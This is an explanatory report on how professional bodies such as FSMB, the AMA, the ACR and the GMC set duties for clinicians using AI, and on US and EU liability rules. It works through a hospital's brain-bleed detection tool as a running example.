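The most specific demands on individual US physicians are in FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). FSMB is the Federation of State Medical Boards, the umbrella group for the state licensing boards. Delegates from all 70 boards adopted the guidance, as FSMB (2024) announced. Under it, a physician who uses an AI tool should:

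- know enough about the tool's design, training data and outputs to judge its reliability and spot bias
- have a reason for following a recommendation, beyond the fact that the tool made it
- document the reason for departing from a recommendation, and be ready to defend that choice if the patient does badly
- check any record that AI has drafted
- tell patients when and how AI plays a part in their care, and get their consent beforehand.

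Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care (the conduct the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same situation) even if the patient does well. Failing to apply human judgment to "any output of AI" violates professional duties. For tools too complex for anyone to explain step by step, FSMB says the physician needs only a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and of why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care.

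FSMB expects that a physician who rejects a tool's recommendation will generally do so because following it would breach the standard of care. A radiologist who sees no bleed on a flagged scan can easily give that reason. But if two treatments are both acceptable and the tool suggests one of them, a physician who prefers the other cannot write down that reason, so it is easier to follow the tool.

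FSMB's 2024 guidance is still current but may soon change. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), a new working group will reassess it, with particular attention to tools that work with little or no physician supervision. The announcement gave no date for the group's report.

The AMA has published more on AI this year, but little of it is guidance on what physicians should do. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes the policies that the AMA's delegates adopted in June. Most are tasks for the AMA itself, such as working with specialty societies and developers on standards for the evidence behind decision-support tools. Others concern insurers, such as the AMA's opposition to letting AI replace a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to cover treatment. The closest to an instruction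 for clinicians is a statement that training is "highly recommended" before anyone uses AI in the medical record.

In August came AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which lists five enduring responsibilities: to preserve trust through human connection, demonstrate and promote clinical judgment, lead the evolution of medical practice, steward the responsible use of technology, and advance the profession. No hospital record could show whether a radiologist had done any of these on a particular night. Under the fourth, physicians are supposed to intervene when technology fails an individual patient, which is closer to a duty but still leaves open how they would know. The AMA has since issued a governance framework for AI agents, as reported by Gleeson (2026), in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*, and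 a policy on whether AI can hold a physician's licence. (It can't, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*)

The AMA's November 2024 policy report, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, is older but more useful to an examiner. In it, the association holds physicians ultimately responsible for choosing and using their tools appropriately. It also wants them to disclose and document any AI that directly affects a medical decision at the point of care. It distinguishes this from informed consent, which it says can bring paperwork and delay.

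That puts the AMA at odds with FSMB, and Eastbrook has to choose between them. Its tool runs before a physician could ask permission, and some of the patients are unconscious. To follow FSMB literally, the hospital would need a consent step before the scan, with an exception for emergencies. A short explanation from the physician afterwards, with a note in the record, would probably satisfy the AMA.

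For a bleed detector, the most relevant document is the *ACR–SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. ACR (2026) announced that its council approved it at this year's annual meeting. On the college's usual schedule, it took effect on 1 October and is due for review within five years.

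Many of the demands in the parameter apply to the radiology practice. The ACR wants each practice to set up a governance group that includes at least one physician who uses the tools, meets regularly and keeps notes. The practice should test each tool on local data, against measures agreed beforehand, and keep monitoring it. Individual radiologists should understand each tool's inputs, the use the regulator cleared it for, and how image quality, patient characteristics and the frequency of the condition affect its performance. They should also be able to read the images without it.

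The ACR advises against using triage software for diagnosis unless the practice has made an informed decision to use it "off-label", meaning outside its authorised purpose. It also recommends against communicating or permanently storing a tool's output unless a physician has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. Eastbrook shows its red marker to emergency physicians before any radiologist has opened the scan, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. The hospital may have a good reason, since an early warning could help a patient who needs surgery. If so, the governance group's notes should record it.

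In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors and sets their professional standards. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* explains that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Doctors should discuss the use of AI, the alternatives and the uncertainties with patients, stay within the limits of their competence, and raise concerns about a system that may put patients at risk. The GMC doesn't ask them to know how a tool was built. It expects the developers, employers and doctors who create, test and update a tool to stay responsible for that work once the tool is in use.

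The GMC's firmest requirement is in paragraph 73 of the 2024 edition of *Good medical practice*, its core standards. Doctors must report adverse incidents involving medical devices, including software, that put someone at risk or could have done so. The tool's failure to detect a bleed that a radiologist caught would therefore count if it could have put the patient at risk.

Other health professions have similar rules. Britain's pharmacy regulator told its members in April that they remain "personally accountable" when they use AI, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement* (2026). Nurses answer to the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which has begun to receive complaints about AI.

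### How a text gains force

Although none of these texts is a statute, they affect clinicians when licensing bodies use them in disciplinary cases, when accreditors apply them, when courts consider them as evidence, or when hospitals write them into their own policies or contracts.

Licence discipline is the harshest of these. The GMC can apply its own standards directly to the doctors it registers, but FSMB has no such power. Its guidance is not binding, according to JD Supra, and each state board decides on discipline. But members of nine boards sat on the committee that drafted the guidance, so it is a reasonable indication of how a board would approach a case. FSMB also tells boards to look harder at a physician's conduct the closer a tool comes to practising medicine. A program that moves scans up a queue would presumably attract less scrutiny than one that proposes treatment.

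Clinicians can no longer treat disciplinary complaints about AI as a hypothetical risk, although the numbers are small and a complaint is only an allegation. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for the UK health service, reported in July that the GMC had received eight such complaints in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Six of the eight from 2025 ended at triage, the GMC's first look at a complaint. The other two went to investigation, where one had closed and one was still open. The Nursing and Midwifery Council had received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026, and one of the five had reached a full investigation.

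Searching for the word "AI" could miss relevant US cases, because a physician who signs an inaccurate AI-drafted note could be disciplined for inadequate medical records. Boards have long disciplined physicians on that ground, which FSMB counts as the basis of 6 percent of all disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. It is safer to search a board's published orders for poor records and missed diagnoses, then read the facts for any mention of software.

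Accreditation applies to the hospital or imaging department. The ACR accredits CT, MRI and other imaging services, and its programmes draw on its practice parameters, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. For AI, the college offers a separate designation, ARCH-AI. Facilities that follow the new parameter can earn it, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. So far, a hospital without the designation can go on using its AI tools. The Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor of US hospitals, has its own guidance and certification for AI.

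A text can also affect a clinician through a lawsuit, where each side can cite it as evidence of what a reasonable colleague would have done. The ACR tries to prevent this use of its parameter. The preamble calls the document an educational tool that nobody should use to establish a legal standard of care, and cautions against using it in litigation over a practitioner's decisions.

Courts have given such disclaimers some weight. The ACR cites a 2013 decision in which the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat an earlier ACR standard on fluoroscopy, a type of live X-ray imaging, as a national rule about who may perform the procedure, pointing to the standard's stated educational purpose. But the college also cites *Stanley v. McCarver*, a 2003 Arizona appeal in which a concurring judge wrote that specialty organisations' published guidelines are useful in determining the standard of care, even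 though the ACR's standards do not establish it by themselves. A disclaimer may therefore reduce a guideline's weight without preventing its use in court. For that reason, the ACR's suggestion that practitioners who take a substantially different approach consider explaining it in the patient's record is sensible.

Hospital policy is the most ordinary way to make professional guidance binding, and it probably affects the most clinicians. A hospital can turn FSMB's "should" into "must", name the person responsible and set a deadline. It can enforce the rule through employment terms or the conditions on which it lets physicians practise there. Eastbrook's night radiologists work for a contractor, so the hospital's policy may not bind them unless the contract incorporates it. If the hospital signed that contract before it bought the tool, the rules may be weakest on the night shift, when they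 matter most.

A court or a hospital policy can give any of these texts force. Only the GMC's standards are tied directly to licence discipline, while the FSMB's guidance depends on the state boards. Only the ACR's parameter is tied to a form of accreditation. The AMA's policies are tied to neither discipline nor accreditation.

### Turning a text into something to check

Most professional guidance mixes duties with hopes. To separate them, an examiner can work through a text sentence by sentence:

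1. Copy the sentence exactly, with its date and version, and keep the verb. "Must", "should", "may" and "is recommended" are different levels of demand.
2. Write down who has to act, what they have to do, when, what record would prove it, and what follows if they don't.
3. If the text does not supply one of these, leave the space blank.
4. Look for the missing parts in the hospital's policy, its contracts and the law.
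5. Have two people apply the result to the same ten cases. If they disagree often, the duty is still too vague to judge anyone by.

The AMA calls for training in the benefits and possible harms of AI-generated documents before AI is used in the record. A training log would prove that the training took place. But the AMA's sentence leaves unclear whether the hospital or the physician must arrange it, and there is no penalty if neither does. An examiner who assumed that the hospital was responsible would be enforcing a requirement the AMA did not write.

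Applying the method to Eastbrook's bleed detector gives three duties that someone could check. The hospital would have to supply the details in italics, because the professional texts don't specify them.

| | Explain a rejected flag | Don't treat a missing marker as a normal scan | Share the tool's results with its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | FSMB | ACR | FSMB and ACR |
| Who | The radiologist who reads the scan | The emergency physician | The hospital, *through its AI governance group* |
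| What | Record why the flag was wrong | *Wait for a radiologist's report* | Give physicians performance reports |
| When | *Before signing the report* | *Before sending the patient home* | *Every three months* |
| Record | The radiology report, matched to the tool's log | Discharge time and report time | Dated reports, with a list of recipients |
| If not done | Possible board action; *peer review* | *Review by the head of the emergency department* | *Escalation to the chief medical officer* |

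The number of notes radiologists must write depends on how the hospital interprets FSMB's documentation requirements. If they must explain only the flags they reject, the year's 485 false flags would take them about four hours, at half a minute a note. But FSMB also says that once a tool produces a result, there must be documentation of how the physician used it. On that interpretation, all 755 flags need a note, including those the radiologist agrees with. If the absence of a flag is also a result, all 10,000 scans need one. The first interpretation is the most sensible for a triage tool, though agreement with a flag is easy enough to record that a hospital might choose the second. The hospital's policy has to state which interpretation it uses.

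A useful note identifies what the tool probably reacted to, such as a calcified area in a named part of the brain. "No haemorrhage" alone doesn't show that the radiologist considered the flag. A standard phrase inserted automatically into every report would be worse, because it would produce a perfect compliance rate whether or not anyone had looked. The auditors should read a sample of the notes for detail specific to the scan, and every note on a rejected flag that turned out to be correct, since a patient may have come to harm in those cases.

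For the missing marker, the examiner can list every patient who left the emergency department before a radiologist had reported the head CT. The list identifies cases to examine, but it does not prove that anyone relied on the marker. A physician may have looked at the scan herself, or got an answer from the radiologist by phone before the written report appeared. The examiner can also compare the share of early discharges before and after the tool arrived. If that share rose from 4 to 9 percent with no change in staffing or in how long reports take, the marker becomes a plausible explanation, and interviews about particular patients can test it.

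Eastbrook's own policy already forbids treating a missing marker as normal. This matters because the American College of Radiology (ACR) has little authority over emergency physicians. The ACR can influence what a hospital buys and how its radiology department works, but it cannot discipline doctors from other specialties.

The duty to share results belongs to the hospital. FSMB wants hospitals and others who select AI tools to educate physicians about them, give them access to performance reports, and review the tools regularly. The ACR's parameter supplies most of the paperwork. For each tool in use, the practice should keep:

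- the model version and the date it went live
- the instructions for use and the intended purpose
- the results of local testing
- the rules for which scans go to the tool and where its output goes
- training logs and monitoring data
- contact details for the tool's clinical sponsor and its maker.

An examiner can ask for this file on the first day, before looking at any scans. If the hospital can't produce it, that is evidence about how the tool is overseen.

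### Whether clinicians can do what the texts ask

FSMB, the AMA, the ACR and the GMC all hold clinicians responsible for their decisions when they use AI, and the three American bodies also expect them to understand the tool. Payne (2024) points out in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that FSMB's position applies even if the employer supplied the tool. Critics object that a duty is unfair, and does little for patients, if the person who has it lacks the time or information to carry it out. Price makes a version of this objection in arguing against relying on the individual clinician. MDDUS, a UK organisation that defends doctors in claims and complaints, argues that AI should support clinical judgment and not "transfer new risks onto the doctors expected to use it".

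The AMA's own report contains some of the best evidence for the critics' point about information. In it, the AMA calls the lack of federal transparency rules a critical gap and concedes that physicians often don't know that AI has been built into their record systems. Yet it also warns that a physician who claims not to have understood a tool will probably have a weaker defence in a malpractice case, and that relying on a tool whose developer has disclosed too little will probably increase the physician's risk. So a developer can withhold information and leave the doctor with more of the liability. The AMA objects to this and has proposed its own liability framework, but until the law changes, the AMA's advice to physicians amounts to a warning.

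The objection about time depends on the tool. Four hours of notes a year for Eastbrook's bleed detector is not a serious burden. The original Epic sepsis model scored each patient every 15 minutes, so a physician with 15 patients would receive 1,440 scores in 24 hours. Nobody could apply human judgment to each one, as FSMB's wording about "any output" would require. FSMB can reasonably answer that it links accountability to risk, and that no board would pursue a physician over an unread score. But the guidance would then need to state when the duty begins, perhaps when a score triggers an alert, and it gives no threshold.

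The professional bodies have a better reply on information. The FSMB asks only for a reasonable interpretation of an output, and it wants hospitals to supply training and performance reports. The ACR assigns testing and monitoring to the practice, and holds the practice and the physician responsible together. It also encourages manufacturers to show a model's confidence level and why it rejected an image. The GMC leaves responsibility for creating, testing and updating a tool with the people who did that work. On this reading, a radiologist has to know what the hospital has found out about the software and use that knowledge on the scan in front of her, but she doesn't have to investigate the software alone.

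Doctors may be less worried than the critics. In interviews described in the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, doctors who had used AI in the previous year recognised the risks but felt confident in managing them. This is weak evidence that they can manage the risks, because the interviews recorded their confidence, not how many errors they caught. The group would also have left out doctors who avoided AI because they distrusted it.

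The larger weakness in the bodies' reply is enforcement. A state board can discipline a physician who fails to understand a tool, but FSMB acknowledges that boards regulate physicians, not the technology, so its requests to hospitals and developers carry no comparable penalty. The ACR can withhold a designation, but that matters only to a hospital that wants one. Clinicians' duties are therefore easier to enforce than the duties of the organisations that are supposed to make it possible for clinicians to meet theirs.

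A hospital can correct much of this imbalance by setting deadlines and consequences in its policy for managers as well as clinicians. An examiner can allow for it by first checking whether the hospital met its duties. At Eastbrook, 64 percent of the tool's flags are false. If the hospital measured that figure and sent it to every radiologist, the examiner can fairly ask why a radiologist accepted a flag without looking closely. If nobody told the night service, the examiner should record the hospital's failure first.

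## Working out who is liable when a patient is harmed

In the United States, a patient with a missed bleed has to sue for compensation, usually for negligence by the clinicians and the hospital, and sometimes for a defect in the tool as well. The fact that someone at Eastbrook ignored professional guidance does not by itself entitle the patient to compensation. State law governs most of these claims, so the details vary by state. Few courts have ruled on clinical AI, and lawyers mostly argue from older cases about doctors, hospitals and ordinary software.

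### Rejecting a correct flag, accepting a wrong one

Negligence means causing harm by falling below the standard of care. The patient has to prove four things, each as more likely than not:

1. The defendant owed the patient a duty of care.
2. The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which lawyers call a breach.
3. The breach caused the injury.
4. The injury is a kind of harm for which the law gives compensation.

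A radiologist who reads a scan owes the patient a duty even if they never meet, so most cases turn on breach and causation.

Suppose Eastbrook's tool flags a scan with a thin bleed just inside the skull. The radiologist mistakes the bleed for a scanner artefact and reports a normal scan. The patient goes home and returns the next day with permanent brain damage. The jury has to decide whether a competent radiologist with the same images and the same flag would have reported a bleed, and each side calls expert radiologists to testify about this. The flag being correct isn't enough to establish negligence. If the bleed was obvious, the radiologist breached the standard of care regardless of the flag.

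If the bleed was faint, the flag is the patient's best evidence, because it gave the doctor a reason to look again. The doctor could answer that 64 percent of Eastbrook's flags are false. The patient's lawyer could fairly reply that a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 3 percent to 36 percent, which is ample reason for a second look. A note about what the tool had probably reacted to would help the doctor show that she took one.

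The patient must also prove that an earlier diagnosis would probably have prevented the disability. If 70 percent of such patients recover well after prompt surgery, the delay probably caused the disability. If only 40 percent do, the patient would probably have been disabled anyway and gets nothing under the traditional rule. Some states instead compensate patients for the lost chance of recovery.

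Suppose the tool flags a harmless calcium deposit, and a second radiologist reports it as a bleed. The emergency team reverses the patient's blood thinner, and two days later he has a stroke. Her reliance on the flag is a weak defence if the maker's instructions describe flags as prompts and the hospital has told its radiologists that most flags are false. But she may not have been negligent if the deposit looked so much like fresh blood that competent readers would have disagreed about it. The patient would also have to show that the team reversed the drug because of her report, and that he would not otherwise have had the stroke.

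In both cases the patient must prove that the decision to follow or reject the output was unreasonable. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, point out that this is hard because a model may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, and a doctor may have had no way of knowing that it was unreliable for this patient. A subgroup audit can give doctors that information. If Eastbrook found that the tool performed badly on patients who had had brain surgery and told its radiologists, a radiologist who accepted the output for one of these patients without checking it would have much less of an excuse.

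### Price, Gerke and Cohen's grid

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the best-known analysis of when physicians may be liable for using AI. It distinguishes eight cases, based on whether the AI's treatment advice matches standard care, whether it is right for the particular patient, and whether the physician follows it.

| | AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Physician | Patient | Likely liability |
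|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard care | Yes | Follows | Unharmed | None |
| 2 | Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Harmed | Yes |
| 3 | Standard care | No | Follows | Harmed | None |
| 4 | Standard care | No | Rejects | Unharmed | None |
| 5 | Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | Unharmed | None |
| 6 | Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects | Harmed | None |
| 7 | Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Harmed | Yes |
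| 8 | Nonstandard care | No | Rejects | Unharmed | None |

A physician is likely to be liable only when she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed (rows 2 and 7), whatever the AI advised. For example, if the standard drug harms a patient whom a newer drug would have helped, the physician who prescribed the standard drug is generally not liable, even if the software recommended the newer one. This gives physicians a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If they do, patients lose the benefit of the AI's advice whenever it correctly favors nonstandard care.

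Rows 6 and 7 are the most likely to change. Once following a tool counts as accepted practice, the physician in row 7 has a defence and the physician in row 6 may lose hers. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected physicians to gain the defence well before they faced the new liability. One reason is that many US courts protect a doctor who follows a practice supported by a respectable minority of the profession. While opinion is changing, that rule can protect both doctors who adopt the tool and those who keep to the older method. Juries may not follow this order, however. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

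The grid needs some adjustment for a diagnostic tool, because a flag doesn't recommend treatment. The equivalent of standard care is the reading a competent radiologist would give. If the radiologist rejects a correct flag on an obvious bleed, she is in row 2. If she rejects a correct flag on a bleed too faint for most competent readers to see, the flag is nonstandard and she is in row 6. Her liability therefore depends on how visible the bleed was, which experts would have to judge. The grid doesn't cover a missing marker, because under the maker's instructions it does not rule out a bleed. An emergency physician who sends a patient home because no marker appeared can therefore hardly claim to have followed the tool's advice.

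### From customary practice to reasonable care

In most negligence cases, common practice is evidence of what is reasonable but doesn't settle the question. Medicine has been an exception in many states, where doctors who followed common practice were protected from liability. Courts occasionally departed from this rule. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people that young.

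The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, has proposed a more general change. It publishes "restatements" of the law, which are not binding on their own but are often adopted by courts. In May 2024 it approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). The new test is reasonable care, meaning the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. Customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*, part of a law school text. Juries may therefore override custom, as Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025) explains, and evidence-based guidelines carry more weight.

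For a tool that few hospitals use, the change could help both patients and doctors. A patient injured at a hospital without a bleed detector could argue that a reasonable hospital would have bought one, even though most had not. To win, the patient would need evidence that the tool improves care in such hospitals, and most products have no such evidence. A small hospital could also cite the phrase "similar circumstances" to argue that it should not have to match a large academic centre. A doctor who was among the first to adopt a well-tested tool could defend that choice with the evidence, even if most of the profession had not yet adopted it.

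The restatement could matter more when a bad habit has become common. Suppose emergency physicians at many hospitals have begun to discharge patients with unflagged scans before a radiologist reports on the scans. That practice would help Eastbrook's physician under the customary test, but a jury applying the reasonable-care test could still find that he should have waited for the report.

One way to think about that choice is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person should take a precaution if

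B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. At Eastbrook, 30 of the 9,245 unflagged scans show a bleed, or 0.32 percent. Suppose that one in ten of those patients, if sent home, would suffer an avoidable injury costing $2 million. The expected loss is then about 0.0032 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $650 for each patient discharged without a report. If an hour in an emergency bed costs $150, the physician should wait. The result is sensitive to the first figure. Patients whom a physician wants to discharge probably look well, and if bleeds are only a quarter as common among them, the expected loss falls to about $160.

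Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects that this kind of calculation fails when nobody can see enough of a tool's workings to estimate the risk. The objection is fair for a hospital that has never tested its tool, but Eastbrook can use its own audit to estimate how often unmarked scans contain bleeds, without access to the software's code.

The restatement's effect depends on the states, which may adopt it at different times and to different degrees. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) advises physicians that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

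### The hospital's liability

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence, its staff's, or both. Its liability for staff negligence is *vicarious*, meaning that it is liable for someone else's negligence. An employer is vicariously liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, and most nurses and many doctors are hospital employees.

Eastbrook's night radiologists work for a contractor, and a hospital is not usually vicariously liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Many states make an exception for *apparent authority*, where the hospital presents the contractor as part of its own service and the patient relies on that. In *Popovich v. Allina Health System* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed such claims against hospitals for the negligence of independent emergency doctors. An emergency patient at Eastbrook would have a good argument, because nobody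 told him that a different company would read his scan and he had no chance to choose another. Some states require proof that the patient would have gone elsewhere had he known, which is difficult for someone who arrived by ambulance.

Lawyers for injured patients tend to sue everyone involved. Stempniak's *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* describes a Georgia case whose defendants include a hospital, a remote-reading company and a telemedicine company. The allegations are unproven so far, and the article doesn't mention AI, but Eastbrook could expect a similar list of defendants.

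A hospital could itself be negligent in how it chose, installed or maintained the tool. Courts already expect hospitals to check doctors' competence before letting them practise there, and to check again periodically. A patient's lawyer could argue by analogy that hospitals should also vet software, though a court may find it strange to treat a purchase as a hiring decision. A claim that the hospital should have constantly supervised each output is less likely to succeed, because courts have been reluctant to require hospitals to supervise treatment decisions as doctors make them.

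*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeal about defective jaw implants, shows how a court might approach a hospital's duty to evaluate products. The court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a badly designed implant that the surgeon had selected, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants' safety. It reasoned that an expensive investigation might not be worth requiring if it merely repeated the FDA's work with less data. It added that if federal law already required an investigation, there would be little reason to excuse a hospital that did it carelessly.

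The argument for a duty to investigate is stronger for clinical AI than it was for implants. An implant is much the same product in every hospital, but a bleed detector's accuracy can depend on local scanners and patients, and only the hospital can test it under those conditions. A hospital that ignores its own test results is in an even weaker legal position. If Eastbrook's safety officer reported that the tool was missing bleeds on a new scanner and nobody acted for three months, a patient scanned on that machine would have a direct claim against the hospital. The hospital's decision to show unreviewed markers to emergency physicians, against the ACR's advice, could also count against it.

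A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act separately addresses discrimination. It applies to hospitals that receive federal health funding, which is nearly all of them. Since May 2025, they have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify patient-care decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Regulators can consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as intended, what the maker told it about possible bias, and whether it has a way of evaluating tools.

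A detector that works only from the image may have no such input, but the rule's general ban on discrimination through decision tools still covers it. If Eastbrook learned that the tool missed far more bleeds in older patients and did nothing, the federal health department's civil rights office could investigate. The investigation would not itself compensate a patient whose bleed was missed, but the patient's lawyer might use its findings as evidence that the hospital was careless.

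### The maker's liability

Product liability makes a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, in principle even if the seller took every possible care. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted installation. A design defect affects every copy, as when a maker trains a bleed detector on too few scans of thin bleeds when it could have obtained more. A warning defect is a failure to disclose a risk, such as poor results on one brand of scanner.

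Patients have struggled to win these claims against software makers. Many courts have treated software as a service or as information, because it is not a physical object and because a doctor makes the final decision. Most states also require the patient to identify a reasonable, safer design. A single missed bleed proves very little, because Eastbrook's detector misses 30 a year while working as advertised. The patient has to explain what was wrong with the design, usually without access to the training data.

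Courts have been open to some claims over software design. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, which Mello and Guha discuss, a court accepted a claim that a hospital software product's confusing interface had led doctors to believe they had placed an order when they had not. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case outside medicine, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot go forward to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a report by the law firm HLC, nevertheless finds that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers.

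The *learned intermediary* doctrine, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs, gives makers further protection. A maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the physician, and need not warn the patient directly. If the instructions for Eastbrook's tool state clearly that a missing marker does not rule out a bleed, the maker can argue that it met this duty and that the physician ignored the warning. The doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient can still claim that the design was defective.

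The learned intermediary doctrine fits triage tools poorly. A physician who prescribes a drug has chosen it for that patient and can read the label first. Eastbrook's detector runs on every head CT, so nobody chooses it for a particular patient, and the emergency physician who sees its marker may never have seen the instructions. A patient's lawyer could therefore argue that there was no real intermediary. Courts have not settled this for triage software.

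FDA review protects some device makers from claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars most such claims about the safety of a device that has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused similar protection for a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because similarity to an older device does not establish safety. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, so their makers remain open to claims. It is less certain whether makers are protected by De Novo authorisation, a route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. Medical Economics cites *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a Louisiana court considered whether De Novo authorisation can block product claims.

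### What courts have decided

The Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, decided in May 2023, is the closest thing to a leading case. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, went to a clinic that offered a HeartWise screening programme of up to 31 tests. The clinic's staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, which entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. The software applied fixed protocols, and the judgment does not describe it as machine learning.

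The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. One of the clinic's doctors said that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him at a follow-up visit in September that he was healthy. He collapsed and died on 5 October of an arrhythmia due to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

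The trial court had ruled for all the defendants without a trial. On appeal, the negligence claim against HeartWise failed, partly because the licence agreement left final decisions about patients to the clinic and diagnosis was the doctors' job. The court also noted that the widow had neither alleged nor had evidence that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, and that her own heart specialist blamed the clinic. The specialist said the programme suited people in their fifties and Sampson should never have gone through it.

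The court revived the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic on procedural grounds, because those defendants had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. It also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise because there was enough evidence that the family had relied on the company's website when choosing the clinic. Three justices dissented in part.

Short accounts of the case make it sound more general than it was. Mello and Guha say the case could go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software's result, but the court did not decide whether they should have. Bettelheim attributes HeartWise's success to the licence agreement, which was only part of the reasoning, and does not mention that the company still faced the fraud claim. Under the judgment, HeartWise would have been responsible for wrong data entry and inaccurate protocols. A patient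 who could show that a detector's model was inaccurate in a specific way would therefore have a better case than Sampson's widow did. A vendor that promises more in its advertising than in its contract risks claims that the contract may not protect it from.

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to AI or other software, some of them from outside healthcare. The medical cases fell into three groups. In some, defective or neglected software for managing care or resources harmed patients, as in *Lowe* and a Georgia case about a hospital that allegedly failed to update a surgical microscope. Others, including *Sampson*, involved clinicians who consulted software when making a decision. The rest concerned software inside devices, including a case in which a patient received a fatal dose of morphine after an error in reprogramming an infusion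 pump.

Plaintiffs often lost because they could show that the software had failed but not how or why. Courts also did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a simple program could affect claims about a machine-learning model that works very differently. Like other studies of court records, the review is useful for learning which arguments succeed but not for estimating how often AI causes harm.

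Rulings on machine learning itself remain scarce. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented US malpractice case had yet centred on AI. No ruling in 2026 appears to have changed this.

Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals estimate each tool's liability risk separately, based on how likely errors are, how likely someone is to catch them, how serious the harm would be, and how likely an injured patient would be to win compensation. Eastbrook's detector would score differently at night than during the day, even though the software is the same, because at night an emergency physician may act before any radiologist has looked at the image.

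Some proposals would move liability away from individual doctors. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite proper use. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible if they require a tool that causes harm, Bettelheim reported. An AMA issue brief divides duties among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen would instead make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. Liability would shift to the developer if it withheld information the hospital needed to adapt and monitor the tool.

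Price and Cohen's proposal would give a clear incentive to the organisation that can test the tool locally and change how staff use it, but it might be hard on small hospitals, which have less money for testing. The AMA's proposal protects doctors who had no choice about a tool, but how far it protects them depends on what counts as "proper use". A physician who treated a missing marker as a normal scan would probably fall outside the protection.

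### The European Union

EU countries keep their own negligence law, so a claim against a doctor works differently in Germany than in France. Product liability law is more uniform. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. A substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring an older product under the new rules.

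The new directive expressly treats software as a product, which removes the main obstacle that American patients face. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When the maker is outside the EU, the patient can generally claim against its importer or authorised representative. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the maker's control may become liable as its maker.

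Two further provisions deal with missing information. If a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm
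- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

Even without any of these, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption.

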